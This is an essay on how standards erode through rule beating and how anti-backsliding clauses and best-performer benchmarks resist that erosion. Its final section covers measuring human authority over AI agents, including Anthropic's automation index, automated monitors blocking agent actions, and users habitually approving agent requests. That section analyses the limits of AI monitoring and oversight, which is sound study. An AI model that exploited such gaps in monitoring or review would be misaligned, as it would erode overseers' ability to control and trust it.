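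Many states also put off the difficult part by setting small annual increases at first and steep ones just before 2014, much as Congress had promised to balance the budget some years later.

When a state lowers a pass mark, it is engaging in rule beating. The wrong-goal trap was more common in schools, and Meadows uses standardised tests to illustrate it. She warns that if people measure education by test performance, they will get test performance. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) found that after the No Child Left Behind Act took effect in Chicago, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. A school's rating depended on how many pupils passed, so schools had most to gain from helping pupils near the pass mark and had a reason to neglect the weakest.

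Still, the act did some good. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, compared states that already held schools accountable for test results with states that had to start doing so. They used NAEP scores, which schools had little reason to inflate, and found clear gains in fourth-grade mathematics but none in reading.

No state reached 100 per cent. By 2011 about half of all public schools were missing their annual targets, and the Obama administration began offering states waivers in return for other reforms. More than 40 states had one by 2014. Congress dropped the deadline in December 2015. Peterson, Barrows and Gift (2016) found in *After Common Core, States Set Rigorous Standards* that most states raised their pass marks between 2013 and 2015. One reason was the new shared curriculum standards, and another was probably that a higher pass mark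 no longer meant more failing schools.

### Treating rule beating as information

Meadows advises against responding to rule beating with stricter enforcement, which she thinks usually leads to more distortion. She tells rule-makers to treat rule beating as useful feedback and to "revise, improve, rescind, or better explain the rules". This is hard to reconcile with her advice to keep standards absolute. Any official who misses a target can say that the rule was badly designed, and in 1987 many members of Congress could have said so sincerely.

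The two pieces of advice are compatible if people separate their goal from how they measure it. Rule beating is evidence against the measure and gives people no reason to lower the goal. When hospitals keep patients in ambulances, the health service can start the clock when the ambulance arrives and keep the four-hour limit. When schools concentrate on pupils near the pass mark, a state can give credit for every pupil's progress. Both changes make the standard harder to game without lowering it. In 1987 Congress did the reverse when it raised the annual deficit limits but still applied them to the projected deficit, which had proved easy to manipulate.

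Sometimes a standard is set at the wrong level, as 100 per cent proficiency was. A revision is easier to trust if the people who propose it would gain nothing from a lower figure, or if they propose it before they know the results.

Meadows also sees rule beating as mainly a response from the lower levels of a hierarchy to rigid or unworkable rules from above. That describes the hospitals and schools fairly well, but not Congress, which was evading a rule it had written for itself.

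### Clauses that forbid weakening

An anti-backsliding clause is a legal provision that allows a standard to be tightened but not weakened. The US law on appliance efficiency, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, has had one since 1987. Congress wrote the first standards for refrigerators, air conditioners and other products into the statute. The Department of Energy must review them at least every six years and tighten them where this is technically feasible and economically justified. The Secretary of Energy may not issue an amended standard that allows a product to use more energy or be less efficient, so each new standard becomes the minimum for the next. For showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals, the ban also covers water use.

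Outsiders can enforce the clause. Anyone harmed by a new standard can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days, and anyone can, after giving notice, sue the department for neglecting a duty the law requires. The most important case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), concerned central air conditioners. The outgoing Clinton administration published a tighter standard in January 2001, and before that standard took effect, the Bush administration tried to replace it with a weaker one. The appeals court in New York ruled that the clause protected the stricter standard as soon as it was published.

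The law has no general exception for cost or hardship, but it lets the department put products with a distinctive and useful feature in a separate class with a different standard. Officials who cannot lower a standard can therefore still remove products from it. In 2020 the department created a class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle within an hour and set no standard for it. The department reversed that decision two years later, but in 2024 another appeals court found its reasons for the reversal inadequate.

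The second Trump administration tested the clause in several ways. In April 2025 the President ordered the department to repeal its definition of a showerhead. Like the states with their pass marks, the administration kept the number, a limit of 2.5 gallons a minute that Congress set in 1992, but changed what it applied to. The repeal cleared the way for counting each nozzle separately, so a fixture with several nozzles could use several times as much water.

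A month later the department announced 47 deregulatory actions, many of them proposals to rescind or reduce appliance standards. For some products, such as wine chillers, it proposed to withdraw the finding that brought them under the law. The 2004 ruling is a serious obstacle to weakening a published standard, but it is less clear that the clause protects a product the law no longer covers.

The clause binds the Secretary but not Congress, which could remove standards more easily. In May 2025 the President signed four resolutions under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent regulations by simple majority. The resolutions cancelled new efficiency standards for tankless gas water heaters, commercial refrigerators and walk-in coolers, along with a rule on testing and labelling. The Act also forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form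 unless Congress authorises it, so the standards for those products are now harder to tighten again. Congress could not use this procedure against older standards, and in November 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld newer, stricter ones for gas furnaces and commercial water heaters against a challenge from the gas industry.

A narrower clause in the Clean Water Act, also from 1987, applies to individual permits. Factories and sewage works need a permit, normally lasting five years, to discharge into American waters. At renewal, the permitting authority generally may not loosen the limits, whether it based them on its own judgement of what treatment could achieve or on the water quality required in the river. People with an interest at stake can sue a polluter that exceeds its limits, or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it neglects a compulsory duty. They can also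 challenge a weakened permit, in federal court if the EPA issued it and usually in state court if a state did.

The exceptions are more generous than those for appliances. An authority can relax a limit if the plant has changed substantially, if new information would have justified a looser limit originally, or if events beyond the operator's control make it necessary. It can also relax the limit to what the plant actually achieves if the operator has installed the required equipment and run it properly but still cannot comply. This last exception comes close to permitting the drift itself. It does not become a general excuse because the operator must make the required effort first, and because no exception allows a limit that is looser than the current national minimum for the industry or that would breach the river's quality standard.

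In March 2025, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA* that an EPA permit cannot make its holder responsible for the quality of the water that receives its discharge. The permit must specify what the holder has to do. An anti-backsliding clause cannot preserve a limit that the agency had no power to impose, or protect waters that the Clean Water Act does not cover. In November 2025, the EPA and the Army proposed a narrower definition of the waters the act covers.

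### Why some standards held

Where targets did not hold, poor results had embarrassed the people who could change the targets. Congress missed its own deficit limits, ministers answered for the waiting times, and state officials chose the pass marks by which the public judged their schools. Officials who keep a refrigerator standard in place have no failure of their own to hide. This may be as important as the anti-backsliding clauses in explaining why the refrigerator standards held, but with so few cases the two explanations are hard to separate.

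Control over the definition mattered as much as control over the number. States redefined proficiency, Congress redefined what counted as spending, and the Department of Energy redefined "showerhead". A fixed number offers little protection if the body that must meet it also decides what it measures. By the same reasoning, an appeals office should not decide for itself what counts as a human decision.

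Starting from a level that people could reach also helped. A renewed water permit begins with the limits in the old one, and the department can adopt only appliance standards that are technically feasible. By contrast, proficiency for every child had no precedent on that scale, and a zero deficit by 1991 depended on the economy as well as on Congress. The budget rules of 1990 lasted longer than the deficit limits partly because they required Congress to control only its own decisions. Hospitals met the four-hour target for years, but they could not keep meeting it when demand outgrew their beds and staff. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* reports more than 2.5 million A&E attendances in October 2026, another record.

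Finally, outsiders must be able to object and win. Patients can complain that their hospital misses the 95 per cent standard, but in practice they can't make it comply. By contrast, the environmental group that sued over air conditioners got the stricter standard restored. Even so, such lawsuits protect a standard only against officials, since a majority in Congress can repeal the standard, the clause that protects it, or both.

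## Standards set by the best performers

A best-performance standard uses the leaders' results as evidence of what everyone else could do. Officials define a group whose members do comparable work, measure them all, and take the best result or the average of the best few. They require everyone to reach that level by a later date, then measure again. Suppose five refrigerators of the same size use 500, 450, 420, 400 and 380 kilowatt-hours a year, and the rule gives their makers five years to reach 380. If one maker reaches 340 in that time, 340 becomes the next requirement.

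Japan has based standards for appliances and cars on the best performers' results since 1998. The United States has done the same for toxic air pollution since 1990, and the European Union for carbon allowances since 2013. All three adjust those results before applying them to others, partly because chance inflates any record result.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan's older efficiency targets relied heavily on what manufacturers told officials they could achieve. *Top Runner Program* (2015), an official brochure, concedes that this may have made them less effective. In 1998 the government amended its energy conservation law to base each target on the most efficient product on the market. The resulting programme covered 11 kinds of product at first and 31 by 2015, including windows and insulation.

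For each kind of product, a working group measures everything on sale, with the industry's help, and finds the best performer in each category. It then adds the improvement it expects from new technology by the target year, which is three to ten years away. Setting a standard takes about a year and a half. Officials review a standard once its target year has passed, but they have no fixed timetable for setting the next one.

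The best product sets the next average that each manufacturer must reach across the units it ships in a category, not a minimum for every unit. IEA's *Top Runner Programme* notes that this also applies to importers. With a target of 300 kilowatt-hours, a company could sell 40 refrigerators that use 330 for every 60 that use 280. Customers keep their choice of models, and the company has a reason to promote its most efficient ones.

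Officials try to compare similar products. A 21-inch television uses more power than a 15-inch one, so a formula links the target to screen size. Officials also ignore some products even if they perform best. These are goods made to order, goods a company sells at a loss to improve its image, and technologies that are unproven or have a tiny market share, though officials still consider those technologies when they estimate future progress. Enforcement is mild. A minister can advise a company that falls well short, then publicise the advice, then order the company to follow it, but only if the company is large enough to matter to national energy use.

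Most of the official results look excellent. According to bigEE, a website on energy efficiency, the average refrigerator's electricity use fell by 43 per cent, from 572 kilowatt-hours in 2005 to 326 in 2010. The forecast was a fall of 21 per cent. The brochure claims that every product category beat expectations, but three of the 26 results in its table fell short, including one of 13.1 per cent against a forecast of 30.3.

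Beating a forecast by a factor of two may only mean that the forecast was too low. Manufacturers know what they are about to launch and have no reason to tell the people who set their targets. The figures also aren't compared with those for similar products outside the programme, which were probably improving too. bigEE's figure for the whole programme, a 19 per cent gain by 2009, assumes that products met their targets. The government's forecasts assumed that the average size and performance of products would stay the same (*Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances*, 2006), so they would overstate the savings if households bought bigger refrigerators.

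The firmest causal evidence is for a side effect of the standards, which is that they made cars heavier. Under Japan's 2010 standards for petrol cars, a car weighing between 1,516 and 1,766 kg had to travel 10.5 km per litre, but one in the next weight class had to travel only 8.9. A maker could therefore cut the target for a 1,760 kg car by 15 per cent by adding 6 kg to it. Ito and Sallee (2013), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, estimated that such rules made the average Japanese car 10 to 20 kg heavier. In another draft, they found a tenth of vehicles bunched at the weight thresholds. Extra weight wastes fuel and makes a car more dangerous to other people in a collision. Their estimates of the annual cost vary between drafts, from $700 million to $1 billion, but the version published in 2018 still concludes that the regulation made cars heavier.

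The weight adjustment, meant to make the comparison fair, made this rule beating possible. Japan's 2030 car standards use a smooth curve, according to ICCT's *Japan 2030 fuel economy standards* (2019), so a few extra kilograms no longer make a car's target suddenly easier, though heavier cars still get easier targets.

The programme can also be slow. *Japan*, a reference page on the country's truck rules, records that standards based on the best trucks of 2002 became fully enforceable only in 2015. APEC's *Household Applicances in Japan and the Philippines* raises a more basic doubt that the most efficient product may be a poor guide to what is technically and economically feasible for other products.

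### The best 12 per cent in American air pollution law

In 1990 the US Congress told the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury, from each category of industrial plant. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42 § 7412* (2014), limits for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12 per cent achieve, counting only plants for which the EPA has data. In a category with fewer than 30 plants, the EPA uses the average of the best five instead. New plants must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.

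In a category of 200 plants, 24 would therefore set the limit for all of them. The EPA must set a stricter limit than this floor if it judges one achievable after considering cost, but it cannot use cost to justify a weaker one. That is stricter than Japan's approach, where officials weigh what manufacturers can afford.

A limit set at the average of the best-performing plants is harder to meet than it sounds, because some of those plants emit more than the average, and even the best plant's emissions vary from one test to the next. The EPA adds a statistical allowance for this variation. It also ranks plants separately for each pollutant, so the mercury limit and the acid gas limit may come from different plants, and possibly no single plant met both.

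The Act leaves out plants that reached the lowest achievable emission rate only recently, broadly within 18 months before the EPA proposes the standard or 30 months before it issues it. The EPA can also divide a category by class, type or size of plant and set lighter requirements for small sources. The President can exempt a plant for two years at a time if the technology is not available and national security requires it. In 2025 President Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal-fired power stations and a number of chemical plants.

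The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it "as necessary". In *Association of Battery Recyclers v. EPA* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that the agency does not have to work out the best 12 per cent again at each review. The best performers' results therefore determine only the initial standard, and later tightening depends on the agency's judgement.

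The EPA's 2012 mercury rule for power stations gives some idea of the results. The EPA estimates that these plants emitted 86 per cent less mercury in 2017 than in 2010. Part of the decline came from cheap gas, which cut coal generation by about 35 per cent, but mercury emissions per unit of coal power still fell by nearly four fifths. It is hard to credit the federal standard with all of that fall because some states had their own mercury rules, but such a steep fall in seven years is difficult to explain without the federal standard.

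### The European Union's carbon benchmarks

A European factory covered by the EU's emissions trading system must hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. It gets some allowances free, to protect it from foreign competitors who pay no carbon price. The European Commission (2026) explains that the cleanest 10 per cent of producers in each sector set the rate of free allowances. Other factories don't have to match them, but the Commission says those with higher emissions must buy the difference.

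The European Commission revises its 54 benchmarks every five years, most recently in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026). For example, the original benchmark for grey cement clinker, the main ingredient of cement, was 0.766 allowances per tonne and dates from 2007–08. The most efficient tenth of plants averaged 0.689 in 2021 and 2022, about 10 per cent lower after 14 years. The Commission assumes the same annual pace for the full 20 years from 2007–08 to 2027–28, which gives a cut of 14.4 per cent and a new benchmark of 0.656.

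The law also requires the 20-year cut to be between 6 and 50 per cent. These limits determine many of the values. The table gives emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product or, for heat, per terajoule.

| Benchmark | Best tenth, 2021–22 | Benchmark, 2026–30 | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cement clinker | 0.689 | 0.656 | Past trend |
| Hot metal (blast-furnace iron) | 1.360 | 1.248 | Minimum cut |
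| Nitric acid | 0.015 | 0.151 | Maximum cut |
| Heat | 7.2 | 31.2 | Maximum cut |

In 35 of the 54 cases, the new benchmark is stricter than the average of the best tenth of plants in 2021–22. For heat, it is more than four times looser than that average. The heat benchmark is a fallback for processes without their own benchmark, so it is used to compare very different factories. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU emissions trading system updates to reward most efficient industrial firms* (2026), the Commission attributes the progress of the best plants to electrification, heat recovery and sustainable biomass, and maintains that the heat benchmark would have changed even without biomass. But the trading system counts sustainable biomass as emitting nothing, and a factory without a nearby supply cannot simply copy one that has it.

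Some plants do not count toward the benchmarks, including small ones that governments have opted out of the system and ones that joined it in 2024. Steelmakers that use direct reduction, a cleaner alternative to the blast furnace, receive allowances under the hot metal benchmark, but their results do not lower it. The Commission also set some plants' emissions to zero because the accounting rules for exported heat had produced negative figures.

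The latest revision was politically contested. In its May draft, the Commission kept emissions from electricity use in the calculation for 14 products, which was worth about €4 billion to industry over five years. The Brussels Times' *EU emissions trading benchmark overhaul may shield industry from cost surge* reported that industry would still get free allowances for about 75 per cent of its emissions. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, praised the Commission for following the rules despite "continuous attacks" in *Implementing act updating benchmark values for free allocation of emission allowances* (2026). *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* (Makuch, 2026) reported that governments approved the benchmarks in June only after the Commission had promised to review its method and give industry more free allowances.

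The cuts that remained were large. Refindustry's *EU updates ETS free-allocation benchmarks for 2026-2030* puts the average fall in free allowances at more than 16 per cent in 2026, with the heat and fuel benchmarks down 34 per cent each. In July the Commission proposed to give back around 80 million allowances under those two benchmarks. According to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), the proposal changes only the maximum rate of reduction and leaves the data and general method as they are. The best performers' results would therefore have less effect on the benchmarks. Parliament and the member states have to agree to the proposal.

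Industrial emissions in the system fell by 3.3 per cent in 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*. The benchmarks probably caused little of this fall. A factory that avoids a tonne of emissions saves one allowance, whether bought or free, so the carbon price gives it much the same incentive under any benchmark. Factories also emit less when they produce less. The benchmarks may soon matter less, since a carbon levy on imports is gradually replacing free allowances, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.

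### Why a successful producer might hold back

Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) deals with local monopolies, such as hospitals or electricity companies, whose prices a regulator sets. If the price just covers a firm's costs, the firm gains nothing by reducing them. Shleifer proposed setting each firm's price at the average cost of similar firms. If the others spend £50 per unit, the firm receives £50 whether it spends £45 or £55, so it keeps whatever it saves. In his model, identical firms then all choose the efficient cost level. The regulator must be willing to let a wasteful firm go bankrupt, because otherwise the firm can ignore the comparison and ask for a higher price.

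The scheme works because a firm's own costs never affect its price. Martin Weitzman, in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), analysed the opposite case, in which a producer's success raises its next target, as it did in Soviet factories. In his model, a factory earns a bonus *b* for each unit above target, and the next target rises by a fraction *λ* of that excess. An extra unit today therefore earns *b* but reduces later bonuses. At an interest rate of *r* per period, its net value to the factory is *br*/(*r* + *λ*). If *r* is 10 per cent and *λ* is 30 per cent, that is a quarter of the official bonus.

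For example, a workshop might produce 100 units a year with ordinary effort. Its manager earns £100 for each unit above the target and loses £100 for each unit below it. The effort of producing *x* extra units costs her the equivalent of £5*x*². If the target is 100 in both years, she produces 10 extra units each year, since an eleventh would cost her more than it earned. Each year her bonus is £1,000 and her effort costs her £500, so she is £1,000 better off over the two years.

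Now suppose the second year's target equals the first year's output. Each extra unit in the first year earns her £100 that year and costs her £100 the next. If she produces 10 extra units in both years, she gains £500 in the first year and loses £500 in the second, when the same work only just meets the target. Her best plan is to produce nothing extra in the first year and 10 extra units in the second, which leaves her £500 better off. A planner who saw only the first year's figures would conclude that the workshop could produce no more than 100 units.

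Comparing her with many other workshops removes most of this incentive. If the second target is the average output of ten workshops, including hers, an extra unit raises her target by a tenth of a unit, and she produces nine extra units in the first year. With a hundred workshops, she would produce 9.9. If the average leaves out her own workshop, as Shleifer recommends, she produces the full 10.

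Even under that rule, the ten managers could all do better by agreeing to hold back. If everyone works hard in both years, the higher target wipes out their first-year gains, leaving them with nothing. If they all stay at 100 in the first year, each ends £500 better off. But a manager who broke the agreement while the others kept it would end £1,000 better off instead of £500, so the agreement is fragile in a large group of strangers. It is much more likely to hold in a small group whose members can watch one another.

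Using the best result instead of the average brings back the ratchet effect for the leader. Suppose one workshop has better machines and produces 108 units with ordinary effort, while the others can reach 110 with maximum effort. Its manager can produce 110 without affecting the next target, but each unit beyond that raises her target by one, so she stops at 110, although she could profitably produce 118 if the target were fixed. The standard then never reflects what the best workshop can do. A rule that based each workshop's target on the best of the others would solve this. The leader's target would be 110 whatever she did, and everyone else's would be 118.

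None of the three schemes does this, but all of them weaken the ratchet effect in other ways. Years pass before a good result raises anyone's target. In an American category of 200 plants, each leader's result has a weight of only one twenty-fourth, though in a category of fewer than 30 it has a weight of one fifth. In a European category of ten plants, the best tenth is a single plant. The exemptions for new leaders also help, because a steelmaker who switches to direct reduction does not cut its own future allowances. This is a sensible reason to keep the best technology out of the benchmark for a while.

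People do hold back in practice. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), firms could demand more of workers who had revealed high ability. Many workers restricted their output to hide their ability, but this almost disappeared once firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs. In *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, Macartney (2016) found the same behaviour in North Carolina schools. The state based schools' targets on their pupils' earlier scores, so a school that kept its pupils for more years had more to lose from raising their scores early. Such schools put in less effort, and most of the difference came from the teachers.

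The best field evidence of collusion comes from a British fruit farm. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied pickers whose pay depended on their output relative to others in the field, so that each fast picker reduced everyone else's pay. When the farm switched to a fixed rate per kilogram, productivity rose by at least 50 per cent. Under the old system, which was meant to make them compete, pickers had slowed down to protect one another's pay. They slowed most when they worked beside friends, and only where they could see one another.

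### Standards that rise too far or fall together

Holding back makes a standard too low, but rivalry can make it too high. Meadows calls this trap escalation. Each competitor tries to slightly exceed the other's performance. Her main example is the arms race, but she also mentions hospitals that compete to have the most advanced diagnostic machines and drive up the cost of care. If two rivals each aim to be 5 per cent ahead of the other, the level doubles after about 14 moves. Meadows accepts that escalation can be useful when people compete for something worthwhile, such as a cure for AIDS, but warns that it is hard to stop even then.

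A standard that only requires people to match the leader stops rising once everyone has caught up. Under Top Runner, officials add expected progress to the best result, and competition for customers can push companies' targets higher still. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted it had manipulated fuel economy data for about 625,000 small cars. While developing one of these models, it had raised its target five times, from 26.4 to 29.2 km per litre, to keep up with rivals, and its engineers could not reach the final figure honestly.

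Meadows suggests that rivals either stop competing or negotiate limits. A regulator can set a limit from the start by naming a level beyond which further improvement isn't worth its cost. Similarly, the Clean Air Act lets the EPA consider a level at which a pollutant does no harm, with an ample margin of safety. The Japanese brochure warns officials against forcing consumers to buy products whose energy savings would never cover their price.

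The opposite danger is that the best performer gets worse along with everyone else. Suppose officials recalculate the standard each year from that year's best result, and every office's performance falls by 3 per cent a year. The standard falls just as fast, and the offices keep their places in the ranking, so the comparison does not reveal the decline. Economists like comparisons with peers because they cancel out whatever affects everyone, such as a recession. But they also cancel out a shared decline, which is likely if, for example, all the offices have bought the same software.

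The hot metal benchmark came close to this. It started at about 1.328, and the best tenth of plants in 2021–22 were worse, at 1.360, though changes in accounting may explain some of the difference. A benchmark that simply followed the leaders would have become looser. The minimum cut of 6 per cent made it stricter instead, without anyone having to decide that the leaders had slipped. Another safeguard is to keep the strictest standard so far as a floor, which combines a best-performance standard with an anti-backsliding clause.

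### What the method needs

A best-performance standard first needs a unit of output that is comparable across firms. A tonne of clinker is close to ideal. A terajoule of heat is less comparable, because it can come from a paper mill that burns its own wood waste or from a factory that has only gas. Officials can adjust for such differences, and Shleifer suggested doing so statistically, using characteristics that firms cannot change. Japan's weight classes instead gave easier targets to heavier cars, which encouraged manufacturers to make cars heavier. Similarly, if a regulator gave easier targets to offices with difficult cases, those offices would soon classify more cases as difficult.

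The measure also has to be trustworthy at the top of the range, where a single false or freakish result does the most damage. An office that inflates its figures misleads people about its own performance, and if it is the leader, it also sets every other office a target that nobody has ever met. The leaders' results therefore need the most checking, preferably by someone who does not work for them. The European Commission spent months checking plants' data before it calculated any averages.

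Finally, at least one performer must have a reason to excel, even though success will make the next standard harder. A Japanese manufacturer can advertise an unusually efficient refrigerator's rating and sell it at a higher price. A European factory that emits less than its benchmark can sell its leftover allowances. The American rule offers leaders no such reward, so it depends on plants that became clean for other reasons, such as strict state laws. Public offices are in a similar position because they have nothing to sell and no customers to win. An office that does outstanding work may receive only a higher target and more cases.

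## Measuring human authority over AI-assisted decisions

Officials cannot apply either of Meadows' remedies without a measure of human authority, because they have nothing to hold fixed and no results to rank. A cement works can calculate the carbon dioxide it releases per tonne of clinker, but an appeals office has no comparable measure of its referees' authority. Officials could count the share of decisions that people make, test how well people review what software drafts, or find out whether people could resume the work themselves, but an office can do well on any one of these measures and badly on the other two.

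### What an office could count

The share of decisions made by people is the easiest measure to collect, but it depends on what counts as a person's decision. Nevada's referees sign every ruling, so counting signatures gives a human share of 100 per cent, however little the referees read. If the state counted only the rulings in which a referee departed from the draft, a careful referee with a good tool would get a low score.

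The share of tasks that software leads can also change without people giving up any of theirs. Suppose people in a laboratory lead 99 tasks and software leads one. If the laboratory adds 34 tasks that software leads, and people keep all of theirs, the software's share rises from 1 to 26 per cent. A simple count also gives trivial and serious decisions equal weight.

Kulveit and colleagues look at people's shares of income and spending across a whole economy. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so people drive most of both supply and demand. If AI systems took over the work, they expect that people would earn a smaller share of income and have less to spend, while AI systems made a growing share of economic decisions. These shares are worth tracking because GDP and living standards could mislead. In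 the milder of the paper's two scenarios, GDP grows quickly and people live well on investments or state payments, but they lose their say in what the economy produces.

The labour share measures authority only roughly, since well-paid staff may have no say in decisions. It also illustrates the lack of external reference points that Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, because the 60 per cent figure is a historical fact and nobody can show that it is the right level.

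Testing the quality of review comes closer to measuring effective authority, but it requires more than counting approvals. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, an AI system that can act, for instance by running code or sending messages. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic thinks this suggests that review can become habitual, but also says that most requests are probably safe. Suppose that 30 in every 1,000 requests are harmful. One user reads them all and refuses exactly those 30. Another refuses 30 at random and stops about one of the harmful ones. Both approve 97 per cent, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. The simplest way is to plant some harmful requests, as in a seeded-error test.

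A high catch rate does not guarantee authority either. The office may ignore the referee's objections, or she may be excellent at correcting drafts but no longer able to write a ruling without one.

An office could measure its ability to take the work back by switching the tool off for a week and recording how many cases its staff decide, and how well. If writing a ruling takes two hours and checking a draft takes 20 minutes, an office that had cut its referees' hours to match the checking could decide only one case in six without the tool. This ability can also decline before the share of decisions made by people changes, if people stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. But the test shows only what staff could do without the tool, so an office could pass it every year and still sign thousands of unread drafts in between.

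### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

The most detailed public figures on how people and AI systems divide work come from AI research. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, wanted to track how much of that research AI systems do, but found the standard database of American jobs too vague. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead lists over sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rates each from 0 to 5. The levels are now known as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

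| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the choices and put the pieces together |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
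| AL5 | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

The levels describe who does the work, which is only loosely related to who decides. At AL4 a person still approves the output, as Nevada's referees do, but the rating is the same whether she studies it carefully or approves it without scrutiny. The step from AL3 to AL4 probably matters most for authority, because that is where people stop making most of the intermediate choices. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and warns that a list based on how people work today would miss research that AI systems did in an entirely different way.

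Anthropic applied the scale to itself in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, is based on Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. By then more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, which leaves at least 64 per cent at AL3, and none had reached AL5.

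Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The models might be biased in Claude's favour, and a newer model might grade the same records differently. Work records are also uneven, because an agent can log every step, while two researchers may decide a project's direction in conversation and write nothing down.

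An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests which way the ratings err. When staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. If it made the same mistake in the index, the true share of AI-led work is above 26 per cent. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a sample of the records and having the same model rate the records from every month. Rating errors probably don't explain all of the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent, but the exact figure is unreliable.

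In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked all of their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month of over a billion decisions. A second system examined transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Business Today reports that the system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, so it must have examined between 50 and 100 million a week, of which people received about one in every one to two million.

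These figures show how much the monitors cover, but not how much they catch. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor blocks too little, just as a 97 per cent approval rate could come from a careful user or a careless one. People have authority over this arrangement if they write the monitor's rules and decide which cases it passes to them. But whether 50 cases a week are enough depends on how many of the other 99,950 are serious, and the company can estimate that only if people read a random sample of them.

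Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research in one week of July, and about 12 per cent of the portion used for AI-driven research. Raj noted in *AI is now building AI* that the company cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. These percentages are an even weaker measure of authority, because they measure how much computing a company devotes to safety rather than what its staff can stop.

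Outsiders have begun to check some of Anthropic's claims. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff, but had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

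In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have crossed that threshold, just as the American states chose their own tests of proficiency.

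### Users who stop approving every step

Anthropic's February study mainly examined how people supervise agents. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

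Anthropic interprets the two changes together as a shift in how people supervise. Newcomers who approve every action have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, users lose nothing by giving up routine approvals, and they may notice more because they no longer click through dozens of harmless requests.

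The less favourable reading is that people have simply got used to the agent, as Senator Daly feared Nevada's referees would. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users give Claude more freedom without intervening much more often. Even at the higher rate, they interrupt fewer than one turn in ten. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, 17 per cent came from users who found it slow, stuck or excessive, and others came from users who had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform Claude in about 3 per cent of turns.

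The interruption rate per turn could also mislead if turns grow longer. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long as newcomers', a rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns interrupted would not mean more interruptions per minute of work.

Anthropic mentions other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of who supervises, and some may have changed the approval setting because it never suited them. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to differ from those who gave up after ten, so the comparison may reflect which users stayed as much as any change in their behavior.

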